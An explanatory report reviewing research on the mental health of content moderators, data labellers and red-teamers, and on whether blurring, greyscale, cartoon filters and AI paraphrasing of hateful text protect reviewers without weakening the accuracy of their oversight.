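# Can AI critiques and pre-screening spare human reviewers harmful material without weakening oversight?

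## Who is exposed to harmful material, and what does good oversight require?

Social media companies and AI developers pay people, often through contractors, to review violent, sexual and hateful material. These reviewers may decide whether a video breaks a platform's rules, which category a sentence belongs in, or whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Many report serious distress. AI models can now do part of this work. They can blur a picture, summarise a text, propose a verdict, or settle a case with no person involved. This could spare reviewers a good deal of harm, but it could also lead them to approve whatever the model has already decided, which would defeat the purpose of human review.

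### The people who do the work

A reviewer is any person who judges harmful material or the output of an AI system. Platform moderators, the best-studied reviewers, decide whether posts flagged by users or software may stay online. *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* (Elaine Nsoesie and Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir, Think Global Health, 2026) estimates that Meta has around 15,000 outsourced moderators and TikTok around 40,000. These numbers are rough because platforms rarely disclose headcounts. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) collected reports of daily quotas between 100 and 1,000 items, including one platform that expected 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each.

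Data labellers sort text, pictures and recordings into categories so that a model can learn from the examples. A filter for abusive text needs many passages that somebody has read and marked as abusive. Workers at the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya did this for ChatGPT, labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, *Beyond Content Exposure*, 2026). OpenAI's outsourced workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour, according to Think Global Health. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), by a team from universities, an NGO and a trade union, traced moderation and labelling work to 43 African countries. Its survey found short-term contracts and psychological strain among 81 workers.

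Red-teamers test AI systems by trying to provoke harmful output before a malicious user does. A red-teamer might use a white supremacist's coded language to get the model to write racist text, document the result and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming differs from content moderation because the tester helps to create the material and has to play the person who wants it.

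In practice, the three jobs overlap. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 workers for *AURA*, and 25 of them did more than one.

### How much distress, and by what measure

Several of the surveys use the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, and a higher total means more distress. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) had 188 moderators complete it online. They found 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range and only 6.9% in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues mistakenly give the moderate-to-severe share as 93.1%, which is the share of all moderators outside the healthy range. The survey was anonymous and shared through professional networks and social media, so moderators harmed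 by the job may have been more likely to respond.

Spence and DeMarco (2025) largely avoided that problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying a single company, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part. Of those 160, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

The African figures are much worse. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, whose distress scores averaged 21.9, against 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company. Of the African sample, 55% scored in the two highest bands, "moderate to severe" and "severe". That figure isn't directly comparable with Spence and DeMarco's 24.4%, which covers everyone above "mild", because the African study counts moderate distress separately. The averages are safer to compare, but they also need care because 62% of the African sample had left the job,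 including every Meta moderator in it, and the study recruited through moderators' own online groups. The 44 people still moderating for TikTok are probably a fairer comparison with a company's current staff, and their average of 17.2 is still far higher.

How abnormal these scores are depends on which general-population average they are compared with. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. Compared with 9.9, the scores of the staff at that one company look almost ordinary.

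Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a narrower and more serious finding than distress. Its symptoms include unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Under the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure through screens is a possible cause if it is part of a person's work. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, measured PTSD with questionnaires and interviews. Among 166 moderators in an international sample, 25.9% reached the questionnaire cut-off for probable PTSD, and 48.5% reached the one for depression. In a second sample of 19 moderators in the Seattle area, five reached the PTSD cut-off, but only one met the criteria for a current diagnosis when trained interviewers assessed all 19.

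That gap is a reason to distrust headline PTSD rates based only on questionnaires. But the interviewers still rated the moderators' post-traumatic symptoms well above those of 26 technology-support workers and data labellers, and found a current mood disorder in three moderators and nobody in the comparison group. These numbers are very small. The comparison labellers had also taken jobs in which they did not expect distressing content, so they do not represent labellers who sort abusive material all day.

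The most serious findings come from a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Lawyers filed reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 Facebook moderators (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the psychiatrist added that many were still in a precarious state about a year after they had stopped moderating. Most of the surveys lack clinical diagnoses like these, but because the moderators were examined for a lawsuit, the reports can't show how common these conditions are among moderators in general.

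There is less evidence about labellers and red-teamers than about moderators, and Zhang and colleagues describe the data outside moderation as limited. Concern about red-teamers rests on analogy and on interviews in which some reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants showed bodily signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was simulated. They also note that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positively about their tasks. It is unclear how common lasting harm is among red-teamers.

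### Does harm rise with the amount seen?

Using a model to show reviewers less harmful material protects them only if seeing less makes them better off, and the evidence for that is merely suggestive. In both surveys that Spence worked on, moderators who saw distressing content daily had more distress, and more trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, than those who saw it rarely. In the survey of a single company, moderators with daily exposure scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 distress scale than those with the rarest exposure, and 4.5 points higher than those with weekly or monthly exposure. Distress was therefore nearly the same in the two less exposed groups, which looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. Abdelkadir and colleagues found about 0.9 points more distress for each step on a seven-step scale of exposure frequency, after adjusting for platform,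 gender and time in the job.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less, perhaps because employers cap the time. A link is hard to detect when everyone's exposure is similar.

None of these studies assessed moderators before they started the job, and all of them rely on moderators' own reports of how much distressing material they see. Someone who is already unwell may find more of the material distressing and so report more exposure. Research on other occupations links the amount of traumatic exposure at work to PTSD, so a causal effect is plausible. The moderator surveys show that distress accompanies the job and is higher among those who report the most frequent exposure, but they don't show how much distress would fall if a tool halved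 what people saw.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs. Trauma symptoms stayed flat from about two months in the job to about fourteen. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers work for TaskUs, which screens recruits for psychological risk and gave all the moderators access to its resilience programme. Only 131 of the 311 remained in the data at the end, and those who fared worst may have left.

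Working conditions account for some of the distress. When Spence and colleagues added supportive coworkers, feedback on the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks to their model, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. The content may still be a cause, since guilt about breaks may itself be a symptom, as they acknowledge. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing. At Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

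Abdelkadir and colleagues describe the working conditions behind such correlations. Their 15 interviewees reported expired work permits, low pay and software that tracked how constantly they worked. One moderator estimated that the two counsellors on a shift could see about 42 of more than 200 staff a day, and others avoided counselling because what they said there reached their managers. Quotas come up throughout these accounts, and OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists them among the recognised causes of strain. But none of the surveys above directly measured the effect of quotas, so their share of the harm is unknown.

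A tool that speeds up decisions can lead moderators to see more videos if their quotas rise. Suppose the moderator with 900 videos a day can decide in 10 seconds instead of 15. If the employer keeps the hours the same and raises the quota to match, the moderator now sees 1,350 videos a day, though each for less time.

### Five kinds of help

A flagged post might consist of a photograph of a beating and a long, abusive caption. A model can help with it in five ways, ranging from deciding almost nothing for the reviewer to deciding everything.

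1. Obscuring blurs, greys out or masks part of the photograph, which hides visual detail and adds nothing. Meta offers its moderators such tools, though McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, cite recent research in which they failed to reduce harm.
2. Rewriting or summarising replaces the caption with milder or shorter wording, which hides the original words and adds the model's reading of them.
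3. A suggested label, such as "graphic violence, remove", hides nothing and adds a verdict before the reviewer has reached one.
4. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with the post, which adds reasons as well as a verdict and steers the reviewer towards some features and away from others.
5. Routing lets the model settle the post alone or send it to a person, usually according to how confident the model is, and it hides whole items. Platforms already rely on it heavily: by OSHwiki's account AI systems make more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

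Pre-screening means any processing a model does before a person judges the material. Critiques also come from scalable oversight, the research field which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check well unaided. Reviewers in that field more often examine faulty answers or code than violent images.

Suggested labels and critiques are poorly suited to protecting reviewers, because the original post stays on the screen. They reduce a reviewer's exposure only if the reviewer looks less closely or stops sooner, which also makes them less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

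### Two outcomes, and why an average hides one of them

Evaluations of any of these tools should measure exposure and oversight quality separately. Exposure is how much harmful material a reviewer perceives, measured by the number of items, how vivid they are and how long the reviewer spends on them. Oversight quality is how accurately reviewers judge, especially on cases the model gets wrong, and how independent their judgement is of the model's.

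A tool that protects reviewers can also weaken oversight. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed Zeyneb (a pseudonym), a former TikTok moderator, who said of a feature that greys out part of an image, "you're going to miss a violation". Other moderators they interviewed wanted software to handle the worst material without human help, though one of them doubted that AI could ever be fully reliable.

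Recall, precision and accuracy are measures of oversight quality. In an invented example, a model checks 100 comments, 20 of which are harmful. It flags 18 comments, and 14 of those are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the model flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, here 14 out of 18, or 78%. Accuracy is the share of all comments that the model judges correctly. It missed six harmful comments and flagged four harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

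A reviewer who copies the model's verdicts without checking them also scores 90%. All six missed comments stay online, all four harmless ones come down, and the employer pays for a second review that corrects none of the model's errors. The table compares this reviewer with a more careful one, who judges the comments without help in one trial and with the model's suggested labels in another.

| Reviewer | Correct where the model is right (90 comments) | Correct where the model is wrong (10 comments) | Overall accuracy |
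|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Careful, without help | 77 | 8 | 85% |
| Careful, with suggested labels | 88 | 3 | 91% |

The labels raise the careful reviewer's average accuracy from 85% to 91%, but the reviewer now catches only three of the model's ten mistakes, down from eight. This is over-reliance, which means doing worse with help than without it on cases where the model is wrong. Under-reliance means still judging wrongly on cases where the model is right, and the table has two such cases left. The average hides the over-reliance because the model is usually right, so small gains on the 90 easy comments outweigh a large drop on the ten that needed a person. Average accuracy is an even worse test when harmful material is rare. If only one comment in 100 were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything would score 99%.

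Automation bias and anchoring can both lead reviewers to over-rely on a model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, as when a reviewer reads a coded slur, sees the label "harmless" and lets the comment through. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first value seen. A reviewer who would have rated a threat 7 out of 10 for severity may rate it 5 after seeing the model's rating of 3. Counting disagreements would not reveal this influence, because the reviewer still disagreed with the model.

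The 91% alone would not show the drop from eight to three either. Seeing the drop requires an unassisted baseline, which is the performance of comparable reviewers who see the original material and no model output. Somebody therefore has to look at the unblurred, unsorted comments, including some that the model has cleared, so testing whether the help works requires some of the exposure it was meant to prevent.

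## Do blurring and greyscale protect reviewers, and do they cost accuracy?

The three main experiments with blurred or greyscale still images found no significant drop in negative feeling from either filter. Blur can also make reviewers much less accurate if they can't lift it. If they can, it seems to reduce accuracy only a little, but it is uncertain whether it protects anyone.

The idea goes back to Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), who asked in *But Who Protects the Moderators?* how to show a reviewer the minimum needed to identify an objectionable image correctly. Companies adopted it before anyone had published an evaluation. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that Microsoft released a video moderation tool with adjustable blur in January 2019 and that Facebook gave its moderators similar controls that May.

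All three experiments used a version of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, in which people rate how strongly they feel emotions such as "alert", "inspired", "upset" and "afraid". Positive and negative emotions get separate scores, so a bored reviewer's positive score can fall without their negative score rising.

### Working moderators at Google

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied Google moderators doing their ordinary work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then 76 reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred ones for another two weeks. Positive feeling rose with greyscale and fell with blur, and neither filter changed negative feeling. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content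 moderation*, report that moderators said greyscale softened the images and blur was frustrating to work with.

Of the three experiments, only this one used professional moderators and a real queue. But it compared the same people before and after the change, so any effect of milder images in the second fortnight would be attributed to the filter. The moderators also knew that their images had changed and could guess why.

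Later researchers disagree about whether the filters in the Google experiment reduced accuracy. Das and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that blur lowers accuracy, while *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of rewriting hateful text, cites it as evidence that the filters left performance intact. Das and colleagues also describe the blur inconsistently. They call it fixed in one place, but say elsewhere that moderators could see the original by hovering the mouse over it.

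### Blur that the reviewer can lift

Das and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker sorted three sexual, three violent and three safe images. Some workers saw the images unblurred, and others saw them under a fixed medium or strong blur. Three more groups started with the strong blur. The first could adjust it across the whole image with a slider, the second could click to clear small regions permanently, and the third could hover over a region to clear it briefly.

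Accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points under the medium fixed blur and by 26.9 points under the strong one. Compared with the unblurred condition, it was 4.5 points lower with the slider, 1.6 points lower with clicking, and 0.4 points higher with hovering. None of the last three differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in completion time.

The effects on wellbeing were less consistent. Workers with the slider reported significantly more positive feeling than those who saw unblurred images. Among workers who hovered, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by the job, against 40% of those without blur. But 51% of the workers who had to click agreed, so a badly designed control may be worse than none. Negative feeling did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

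This evidence is too weak to justify calling adjustable blur "healthier", as the paper's title does. After nine images, workers could only guess how a full day of moderation would affect them. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 30 to 38 people, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers also compared the groups on many outcomes, so one or two of the favourable results could be due to chance.

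Das and colleagues also logged clicks, mouse movements and time, but they do not report how much of each image people uncovered, so we can't tell how much exposure the blur prevented. A worker who moves the blur slider to zero sees everything. Accuracy may have held up because people needed to see only a small part of each image, or because they uncovered nearly all of it, in which case the blur spared them very little.

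### The 2026 null result

Lewitzka and colleagues ran two larger experiments and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, judged 32 images against rules modelled on Facebook's. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing content such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. Then they read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind unbidden. These unbidden memories, called intrusions, are a central symptom of PTSD.

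In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to unaltered, greyscale or blurred images. The task upset all three groups about equally. Image type explained almost none of the variation in how much negative feeling, positive feeling or anxiety changed, and about 1% of the variation in the number of intrusions.

A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for negative feeling was 0.05, meaning the data were 20 times more likely if the filters made no difference than if they made one. It was 0.06 for positive feeling, 0.04 for anxiety and 0.10 for the number of intrusions. These values depend on the assumed size of a real effect, for which the researchers used a standard default. The estimate for intrusions is less certain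 than its Bayes factor suggests. In a separate analysis suited to counts, people who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusions than people who saw unaltered ones, but the plausible range ran from 6% fewer to more than twice as many.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose a format for the whole task. Only 14% picked blur and 16% picked greyscale. Half of those who kept the images unaltered said they did so to judge accurately. Real moderators often have accuracy targets, so they may leave optional filters off for the same reason.

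Those who chose a filter fared about as well as those who didn't. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for positive feeling and 0.03 for both anxiety and the number of intrusions. Negative feeling rose 0.18 standard deviations less among those who chose a filter, but the plausible range included zero and the Bayes factor of 0.41 was close to neutral. Intrusions were 0.31 standard deviations more distressing for those who chose a filter. The filter may not have caused that, because people who are more sensitive to gore are probably more likely to want one.

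Accuracy barely changed either. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, participants in the first experiment averaged 13.56 correct without a filter, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale. These scores are weak evidence that the filters preserve accuracy. The researchers had adjusted the blur beforehand until people could describe every image, and they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14 violations, so almost everyone who remained was bound to score well. The test also left out borderline cases, where a lost detail is most likely to change the verdict.

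| Experiment | Participants | Could they see the original? | Negative feeling | Positive feeling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan | 113 Google moderators, two weeks with a filter | Yes | No change | Up with greyscale, down with blur | Accounts conflict |
| Das and colleagues | Crowdworkers, nine images each | Only with slider, click or hover | No significant difference | Up with slider | Down with fixed blur, about the same with adjustable blur |
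| Lewitzka and colleagues, first experiment | 309 crowdworkers, 32 images each | No | No difference | No difference | About the same, on clear cases |
| Lewitzka and colleagues, second experiment | 365 crowdworkers, 32 images each | Only by choosing it for the whole task | No significant difference | No difference | About the same, on clear cases |

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. None found a significant change in negative feeling. The favourable results were for positive feeling and, in one experiment, expected exhaustion. Feeling more "alert" or "inspired" may improve a moderator's day, but it is a different benefit from feeling less "upset" or "afraid".

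Blur may help only when people can adjust it. That would explain some of the remaining differences but not all of them, because Google's moderators could lift their blur by hovering and still disliked it. Lewitzka and colleagues themselves suggest that adjustability may matter. They tested one fixed level of blur and one of greyscale, and they don't claim that every kind of modification fails, so their null result doesn't refute the findings on sliders and hovering.

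Workload may explain that better. Hovering over nine images is easy, and crowdworkers in a 15-minute task would hardly notice the nuisance. A moderator with a daily quota in the hundreds has to hover all day, and each time sees something horrible clearly. Only about 8% of participants in the first 2026 experiment and 5% in the second had any moderation experience, so those results may not carry over to professionals either.

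Expectation probably matters too. Google's moderators had just spent two weeks with unaltered images, so they could compare the altered ones with those and may have expected to feel better. In the first 2026 experiment, each person saw only one format and had no reason to think of it as protection. This could explain why greyscale raised positive feeling at Google but had no effect on it in the later experiment. Expectation could not explain why blur lowered positive feeling at Google, where irritation seems the likelier cause.

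Some evidence suggests that greyscale has a real but brief benefit. In *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (2023), people reacted more strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures when they saw them in colour. But they rated single pictures, and a slightly weaker reaction to each one may not necessarily leave a person in a better mood after seeing 32.

All three experiments could also have missed small effects. Lewitzka and colleagues designed theirs to detect small-to-medium differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. A benefit half that size could still matter to someone who moderates for years. The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting harm. Only the 2026 experiments counted intrusions, and they did so within minutes of the task.

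### Do people imagine what the blur hides?

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may imagine the details a filter removes. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. In a greyscale photograph, they may mistake a spilled drink for blood. If people do fill in details this way, a filtered image could upset them at least as much as the original would.

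Participants did report imagining what they couldn't see. On a four-point scale, those who saw blurred images in the first experiment rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76, and those who saw greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.80. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so their ratings are hard to compare. The researchers also did not vary how much people imagined, so they couldn't test whether imagining caused any distress.

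After the second experiment, people who had chosen a filter remembered the images less vividly than the others, by about half a standard deviation. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which people end up with the same mental picture as if they had seen the original. But the people who had chosen a filter were no less anxious and had about as many intrusions, so something other than a vivid mental picture seems to have kept them distressed.

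*Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands* (2024) argues that a filtered scene affects people emotionally only if they understand what it shows. If a reviewer can make out a beheading through the blur, the missing detail may hardly matter. Reviewers have to understand an image to judge it, so if understanding also causes their distress, a filter weak enough to preserve accuracy would preserve most of the distress too.

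An image blurred so strongly that nobody can make it out should be at least as upsetting as a clear one if imagination causes the distress, but less upsetting if understanding does. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, 19% of workers with the strong fixed blur expected the job to drain them emotionally, compared with 40% of those without blur. This favours understanding, though the groups were small and the question was hypothetical. The same blur also lowered their accuracy by 27 points.

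### Drawings, cartoons and video

Newer filters are designed to avoid this trade-off by redrawing the image. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) showed filtered images to 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned photographs into grey drawings lowered ratings of negative feelings by 30%, and 97% of participants could describe the scene, compared with 7% under a conventional blur. That blur must have been far heavier than the one in the 2026 experiments.

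These are the most promising results for any filter, but the study's design favored the filter. The same people rated both the filtered and the original version of each image, which may have exaggerated the difference, and they could easily guess which version the researchers hoped they would find milder. Describing a scene is also easier than deciding whether it breaks a rule. A filter that made images look like paintings lowered negative ratings by 38%, but some participants found the filtered images unsettling. One described an injured person and added that the lack of clarity was "what makes it a bit disturbing", as the imagination hypothesis would predict.

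Many of these professionals eventually have to inspect the original. Participants suggested looking at the drawing first to prepare themselves. That might soften the shock, but they would still have to view the original as well as the drawing.

Video is harder to filter because events move quickly and sound carries part of the distress. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 280 crowdworkers ten short clips of car crashes with no injured people in view. Workers answered three questions about each clip, on the weather, the location and the number of cars. Those who saw the original clips averaged 22.4 correct answers out of 30, compared with 21.1 for greyscale, 18.0 for blur and 13.2 for a filter that made the clips look like cartoons.

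The cartoon filter appeared to protect mood best. Among workers who saw the original clips, six of ten negative emotions rose significantly during the task. Five rose significantly with blur, six with greyscale and none with cartoons. But Lee and colleagues compared each group only with its own starting point, so they didn't test whether the cartoon group fared better than the group that saw the originals. Two groups can change by almost the same amount even when only one change is statistically significant. The cartoon group also got fewer than half of the answers right, so some of its members may have stayed calm because they couldn't tell what was happening.

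Lee and colleagues suspect that anonymous workers rushed the task. In a supervised three-day study, people with the cartoon filter were as accurate as those without it. Each condition had only three people, so this shows little more than that careful viewers can sometimes stay accurate with the filter. In separate interviews, one participant pointed out that the filters changed the picture but not the sound of screams and crying.

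Workers who watched pleasant clips between the crashes also fared well, with only one negative emotion rising significantly and little loss of accuracy. But in an experiment that McDonough and colleagues describe, looking at pictures of things like baby animals during breaks in a simulated task increased experienced moderators' stress.

Some recent tools alter only part of an image. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents a system for social media users that can cover the upsetting region with a solid rectangle or redraw the picture in a style such as Cubism or Studio Ghibli animation. Reviewers would need to be more cautious with it than users are. If the model covers the wrong region, the reviewer sees the upsetting content in full and may lose the evidence. The Ghibli style also gives serious scenes what the designers call "cuteness and warmth", which could make a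 violent image seem less severe.

### Control, belief and imaginary glass

Choosing what to look at, and when, might help reviewers even if they end up seeing the same material. A psychologist on Facebook's wellbeing team argued this when the company introduced its controls, and Das and colleagues make a similar argument. The slider result is consistent with this. But workers who clicked to reveal the image had just as much control and reported the most exhaustion, so control alone is not enough. The 2026 participants had much less control, since they made one choice before seeing any of the images.

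Control can also have a drawback. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) found that the blurred screens Instagram puts over sensitive pictures made people anxious about what was underneath and did not soften their reactions once they looked. Unlike Instagram users, who can scroll past, reviewers usually have to look, so every blurred image could cause a moment of dread before they see it.

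A sense of control creates expectations, and people are poor judges of what protects them. In the second 2026 experiment, 68% of those who chose greyscale said it made the images less upsetting, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's.

McDonough and colleagues found something similar with a technique that doesn't obscure the images. They asked 100 people moderating disturbing images to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen, as guides for journalists recommend, and reminded them three times. A comparison group of 102 people got no such instruction. The two groups averaged almost the same number of intrusions (9.4 and 9.9), and the data were about six times more likely if the technique made no difference than if it did. The evidence also favoured no effect on anxiety or mood, by factors of three to six.

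The one benefit was that, among people who had intrusions, those who imagined the glass found them less vivid, by 0.55 standard deviations, and less unwanted and intrusive. The researchers discount this because distress and emotional intensity did not fall significantly, and they advise against recommending the technique. That seems right because it might give moderators false confidence, though the drop in vividness is large enough to justify another test. The 40 people who thought the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than the 60 who didn't. They may have been more sensitive to the images and keener to believe that something was protecting them.

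Overlapping teams ran the glass and filter experiments of 2026 using much the same task, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

### What a decisive trial would need

The most useful trial would randomly assign working moderators to unaltered images, a fixed filter, or blur that they can adjust on each image. To reliably detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in total. That is far more people than any experiment so far has included, but only a small fraction of Meta's outsourced moderators. The trial would have to be larger if the employer assigned whole teams instead of individuals.

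The software should record which parts of each image a moderator uncovers and for how long. Without that record, nobody could tell whether adjustable blur had reduced exposure or just added a step. Quotas should stay the same in every group, so that moderators with a faster tool aren't given more images.

A test of whether blurring and greyscale reduce accuracy should be hard enough that moderators can make mistakes. The queue should include borderline images on which a separate panel has already agreed after seeing the originals, and the analysis should include moderators who do badly. The researchers should also decide in advance how much loss of accuracy they will accept. For a moderator who judges 500 items a day, a loss of one percentage point means five more wrong decisions daily.

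Moderators will always know whether their images are blurred, so the trial can't hide the treatment to rule out the effect of expecting it to help. It could add a fourth group whose filter looks protective but conceals nothing, such as a faint tint. If that group improved as much as the group with real blur, the benefit would probably come from believing the filter helps.

The follow-up should last months. Moderators could record intrusions in a daily diary, and trained interviewers who don't know which filter each person used could assess PTSD and depression at the start and end. Gauthier and colleagues made similar assessments of a small group of moderators, but only once.

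## Can harmful text be softened or summarised without misleading the reviewer?

Softening abusive text seems to do little harm to reviewers' decisions about whether to remove it, though the evidence is thin. But softening makes them rate the abuse as less severe, which matters if anyone acts on the rating. Summaries can save reviewers far more reading, but someone who sees only the summary usually can't tell when it has left out or toned down something important.

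Text is harder to filter than a photograph, which can be blurred or shown in greyscale. A written threat upsets people because of what it means, and its meaning is also the evidence that it breaks a rule. If a rewrite removes all the menace, the reviewer can no longer see that the original broke a rule.

### Rewriting abusive comments

*HateBuffer* tested a tool that softens hateful comments before a moderator reads them. The tool hides the target of the comment, then replaces the abusive expression with a milder one. In one comment from the study, which blamed women for Korea's "downfall", a grey box covers the word "women" and "downfall" becomes "embarrassing moment". Moderators can click on either change to see the original wording.

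The language model GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each comment, instructed to keep the meaning and change only the offensive words. Software discarded those that differed too much from the original, and two of the researchers picked the best three by hand. Human annotators had already marked the target and the abuse in each comment. A platform would have to automate these human steps, so the experiment shows how softening works after people have removed the bad paraphrases.

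Eighty people, only 11 of them with moderation experience, judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20. The comparison group saw the original comments with the target highlighted and the abuse underlined, so even this group had some help.

| What the group saw | Accuracy | Recall (hateful comments deleted) | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Minutes for 100 comments |
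|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with highlights | 79% | 62% | 3.94 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Abuse paraphrased | 80% | 67% | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both changes, original on request | 79% | 71% | 3.58 | 25.2 |

None of the differences in accuracy or recall was statistically significant, but groups of 20 are too small to show that the changes are safe. For hidden targets, the results are compatible with anything from a 12-point loss of accuracy to a 4-point gain.

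The researchers suggest that recall was higher with paraphrases because people read more slowly and carefully. But the group that could reveal the originals may have been more willing to delete comments. On average, its members deleted four or five more hateful comments than the comparison group and about four or five more harmless ones, so they do not seem to have been better at telling the two apart. (These figures are approximate because the paper lists some individual recall scores, such as 0.01, that are impossible with 50 hateful comments.) One participant who saw only paraphrases said she often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

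Hiding the target is a particular problem because whether a comment counts as hate speech often depends on whom it attacks. One participant said she would have let the comment about Korea's downfall stand if it had blamed criminals. Sometimes the word used for the group is itself what breaks the rules. When people who had worked only from altered comments reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these contained a slur that the tool had covered or replaced with a neutral name for the group.

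These slurs also weaken the researchers' argument that a paraphrase changes only the style of a comment, and that a decision about the paraphrase should therefore hold for the original. With a slur, the choice of word breaks the rule. Appeals would be awkward too, since users would be defending words the moderator might never have read.

The tool did not measurably protect participants' mood. The balance of positive over negative feeling fell by 8 to 11 points in every group, on a scale from −24 to +24. Fatigue also rose in every group, and neither measure differed significantly between groups after the task. Yet 75% of those asked about the paraphrases agreed that the paraphrases had protected their wellbeing. People who chose greyscale images had been similarly mistaken about how much the filter helped them.

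Time may explain part of this. People given paraphrases took 44% longer than the comparison group, so they spent more time on each comment even though it was milder. Many also said they had tried to work out the original wording, which takes effort and brings the abuse back to mind. At that pace, a moderator who now reviews 500 comments would finish about 350 in the same time, so they would see fewer comments only if the employer lowered the quota to match.

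Altering the comments may have had a benefit that the questionnaires didn't capture. Some people who read the originals worried that the hateful opinions were starting to influence them, while some who read altered comments said they felt more distant from those opinions. A half-hour session is too short to show whether that distance lasts.

### When a milder rating matters

The drop in severity ratings matters most for oversight. All three groups that saw altered comments rated the hateful ones about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the comparison group. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each person's tendency to rate high or low.

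Participants may have accurately rated the milder comments on their screens, but a platform's rules apply to what the user wrote. Giving participants access to the original didn't solve the problem, since the group that could reveal it gave ratings just as low as the others. Some members of that group rarely looked, including one who revealed the original only twice. Others may have anchored on the softened version. The average ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

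A lower rating does little harm when the only choice is to remove or keep a comment. If a reviewer would have rated a comment 4.6 and now rates it 4.3, the comment is still removed. The lower rating can change the decision only for comments close to the cutoff.

The shift matters more when the rating has consequences. Suppose a platform suspends users whose comments score 4 or more and warns the rest. If a comment that would have scored 4.2 now scores 3.9, its author gets a warning instead of a suspension. The same shift could move a threat down the queue for urgent cases.

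Softening text may do the most damage when the ratings are used to train a model. If a labeller rates a softened paraphrase but the developer stores that rating with the original comment, the model learns to rate the original wording too mildly. It can then repeat the error across the comments it checks.

Adding 0.3 to every score wouldn't fix this, because paraphrasing softens some comments more than others. It would be safer to let reviewers remove comments based on the paraphrase but require them to read the original before grading severity. This would still spare them some of the abuse, but not when the grade matters.

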